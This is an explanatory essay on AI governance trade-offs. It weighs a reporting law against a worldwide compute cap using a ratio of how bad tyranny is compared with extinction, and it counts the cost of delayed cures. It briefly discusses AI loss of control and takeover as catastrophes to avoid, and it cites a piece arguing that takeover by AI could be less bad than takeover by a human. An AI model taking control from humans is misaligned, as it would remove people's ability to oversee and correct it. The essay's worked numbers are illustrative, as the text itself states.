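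Waiting can be valuable if governments use the time to learn how severe the danger from AI is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the danger is severe, in which case a cap would prevent 50 units of harm. If the danger is mild, the cap would cause 20 units of harm and have no benefit. Imposing a permanent cap now would prevent 10 units of harm on average and cause 16. If governments could instead spend 1 unit on inspection methods and research that would reveal how severe the danger is, they could impose the cap only when it was needed, for an average gain of 9 units after subtracting the 1 spent. Waiting is less valuable if the disaster might happen before the cap is in place. If that happened in half of the severe cases, the average gain would fall to 4.

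In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models learning in more detail. Developers have a system that could cause a catastrophe, but they do not know whether the chance is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. They make it safer over time and test it each time they have cut the risk by another 20%. A riskier system is more likely to fail a test. The best launch date in this model depends on the results. Developers should launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing. Bostrom warns that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

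For the compute cap, this rule favours preparing before deciding. Windows on Theory recommends research on how to verify a pause, so that governments have the choice, but warns that verification could be very difficult. Developers might disguise training as simply running a model, and inspectors might struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research.

People on both sides can appeal to the value of keeping options open, because they disagree about which step is irreversible. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are on thousands of private computers, which is a reason to impose a temporary cap early. The argument for waiting is that an authority strong enough to enforce the cap may refuse to disband. Even an inspection system kept on standby would carry the risk that a government could quickly turn it into a tool of totalitarian control.

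Bostrom lists several ways a temporary pause could close off options. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. It could also become a permanent ban. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could make a sudden and more dangerous jump in ability when it ended. A fixed end date would therefore make a pause reversible only if the pause's effects could end on that date too.

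### Is permanent tyranny worse than extinction?

All of these rules require comparing how bad the two catastrophes are. Let *b* be how many times worse permanent tyranny is than the catastrophe that a measure would prevent. If they are equally bad, *b* is 1.

On a scale where a good long-term future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a tyranny in which life is poor but worth living might be worth 20. Tyranny then loses 80 points and extinction loses 100, so *b* is 0.8. *b* exceeds 1 only if the tyranny is worse than extinction. For example, a tyranny worth −100 would have a *b* of 2.

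McMahan argued for a low *b* in the old debate about whether it was better to be "red" or dead. He thought that most people under Soviet rule found their lives worth living, and that most people in the West would too if they lived under it. His main reason was that a nuclear war might prevent all future generations from existing. He concluded that some extra risk of Soviet domination was worth accepting to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

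Three years after he wrote, the communist governments of eastern Europe began to fall. People can recover from domination but not from extinction. They could not recover from a truly permanent tyranny either, but nobody could know at the start that a particular tyranny would be permanent. If the tyranny worth −100 had a 40% chance of collapsing in time to leave a good future, its expected value would be −20, and *b* would fall from 2 to 1.2.

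Others think *b* is above 1. In the comments on Tabarrok's essay, the reader Rudi C wrote that extinction would be preferable to "a totalitarian stagnant state", and suspected that people who want totalitarianism have never lived under it. Another reader replied that people who want extinction have never experienced that either. A third feared that a worldwide regime would develop AI specifically to oppress almost everyone, which would make extinction the better outcome.

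The choice also depends on whether it is bad for future people never to exist. Some philosophers say it cannot be, because there is nobody for it to be bad for. On their view, extinction harms only the people alive at the time, but a tyranny could also harm every miserable person born under it. If the tyranny lasted for thousands of years, *b* could be very large. McMahan rejected this view and held that the existence of future generations is of the utmost moral importance.

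A loss of control over AI might not kill everyone, which makes the comparison harder. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) suggests that a takeover by a person could be worse than one by AI, partly because future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. In the LessWrong discussion of the piece, a former member of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, replied that several people had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better on average. Almost everyone would agree that permanent tyranny would be many times worse than a smaller catastrophe, such as an attack that killed a million people.

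There may be no single correct *b*. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* uses slowing AI research as an example of a choice people have to make without a definite value for some of the outcomes. If there is no single correct *b*, the most anyone can do is find out which values of *b* a proposal depends on.

### What a year of delay costs

A measure that delays AI may also delay cures, so extinction and tyranny are not the only harms to weigh. Kokotajlo and Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, discussed this problem in the comments on Tabarrok's essay. Barnett did not want to sacrifice everyone he knew for a slightly better chance that humanity would survive.

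Before the pandemic, about 0.7% of the world's people died each year. If AI would soon end most deaths, a one-year pause would result in the deaths of about 0.7% of living people, or more than 55 million. Extinction would kill everyone. For someone who counts only living people, a one-year pause is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points, for example from 10% to below 9.3%.

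Kokotajlo accepted this 0.7-point threshold for people who focus on the living and set aside cryonics and more exotic considerations, such as whether the world is a simulation. He thought a pause starting around the arrival of AGI would easily meet it, improving the odds by at least ten points. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10%, so he doubted that any measure could reduce it by ten points. He found it plausible that a pause could beat 0.7 points but was sceptical of the explanations he had heard of how it would make AI safer. Although they accepted the same threshold, they disagreed about what researchers would achieve during a pause.

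The figure of 0.7 rests on several assumptions. If AI would prevent only half of deaths, the pause would need to remove 0.35 points of risk. If the catastrophe would kill only half of humanity, the pause would need to remove 1.4 points. The calculation also assumes that everyone who dies during the pause loses as much as the average person would lose in an extinction, which makes sense if AI can reverse ageing. But most people who die in a given year are old. If AI would give them only 10 more years, while extinction would take 40 from the average person, the figure would fall to less than 0.2.

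The pause must also delay the cures by a full year. Slow clinical trials would not by themselves shorten that delay, since a pause would push back the whole schedule. But a pause that applied only to the most powerful models, and let medical AI continue, could delay cures much less.

Bostrom takes the same approach further. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400. Launching it at once would then give a higher average life expectancy than never building it, unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The 97% limit is more useful for showing what is wrong with averaging life-years than for guiding action, since few people would accept a 97% chance of immediate death in return for a 3% chance of a very long life.

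Bostrom's later models allow for such caution and for safety research that improves with time. In these models, the best course is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that the models do not by themselves imply any particular policy, and he leaves the consideration of future generations to later work.

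If we also count future generations, and they could include 100 times as many people as are now alive, 101 times as many lives would be lost to extinction, but the same number as before to the pause. The pause would then need to reduce extinction risk by only about 0.007 points. Delay therefore matters much less, but the dispute about *b* remains. Counting future generations also does not automatically favour stronger governance, because a permanent tyranny would harm them too.

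### Two proposals compared

With *b* defined, the comparison takes one line. Let *r* be the catastrophe risk that a measure removes and *t* the tyranny risk that it adds, both in percentage points. Ignoring the cost of delay, the measure passes if

*r* > *b* × *t*.

The numbers in these two examples are invented. A reporting law makes companies disclose what their most capable models can do. It lowers extinction risk by 0.5 points and raises tyranny risk by 0.02 points, so it passes if *b* is below 25. A worldwide compute cap lowers extinction risk by 5 points and raises tyranny risk by 2 points, so it passes only if *b* is below 2.5.

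Someone who accepted these numbers would reject the reporting law only if they thought tyranny was at least 25 times as bad as extinction. On the scale where a good future is worth 100, that means valuing tyranny at −2,400 or less. Rejecting the cap would require a value of only −150, which is much easier to believe.

The law is also the safer choice if the estimates are wrong. If each measure removed half as much risk as expected and added twice as much, the law would still pass the test for any *b* below 6.25. The cap would pass only for *b* below about 0.6, so it would fail even for someone who thought the two catastrophes equally bad (*b* = 1).

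The law passes more easily, but that does not make it the better choice. If *b* is 1 and the original numbers are right, the cap lowers the combined risk by 3 points and the law lowers it by 0.48. The cap remains better until *b* reaches about 2.3. Someone who wants the world to be as safe as possible may therefore prefer the cap, while someone who distrusts the numbers may prefer the law.

With the harm from delay included as *d*, a measure passes if *r* > *b* × *t* + *d*. Each year of delay adds 0.7 to *d* for someone who counts only living people and accepts the other assumptions behind the 0.7 figure. Suppose the reporting law delays AI by a month and the cap delays it by five years.

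| Proposal | Passes if *b* is below: no cost of delay | Counting only living people | Also counting 100 times as many future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting law | 25 | 22 | 25 |
| Worldwide compute cap | 2.5 | 0.75 | 2.5 |

The assessment of the law hardly changes, but the cap now fails for anyone who counts only living people and thinks tyranny is at least as bad as extinction. On that view, a cap that delayed AI by more than about seven years would fail even if it added no risk of tyranny. Once future people count, the harm from delay almost disappears and the assessment of the cap returns to what it was before.

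A shorter cap might do better. Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would bring about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Suppose a one-year cap removed half as much risk as the five-year cap, or 2.5 points, and added only a quarter as much tyranny risk, or 0.5 points. Counting only living people, the one-year cap would pass for any *b* below 3.6. But if the authority stayed in place after the year ended, and the tyranny risk remained at 2 points, the cap would pass only for *b* below 0.9.

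If a measure makes tyranny less likely, as limits on the state's own use of AI might, *t* is negative. The measure then passes for every value of *b* unless the loss from delay is too large.

### Questions to ask about any proposal

- Which catastrophe would it make less likely, by roughly how much, and compared with what alternative?
- What would officials be able to learn or control, and what could the worst plausible officeholder do with that?
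- Could it make tyranny less likely, for example by exposing secret projects or limiting the government's own use of AI?
- How much worse than the catastrophe would tyranny have to be for the proposal to fail?
- Does it still pass if it removes half as much risk as its supporters expect and adds twice as much?
- How long would it delay useful AI, and does the answer depend on whether future generations count?
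- Who could end it, and would they still be able to if the people running it objected?
- What would it reveal that would help with the next decision, and would that information arrive in time?
- Could a weaker measure remove most of the same risk?
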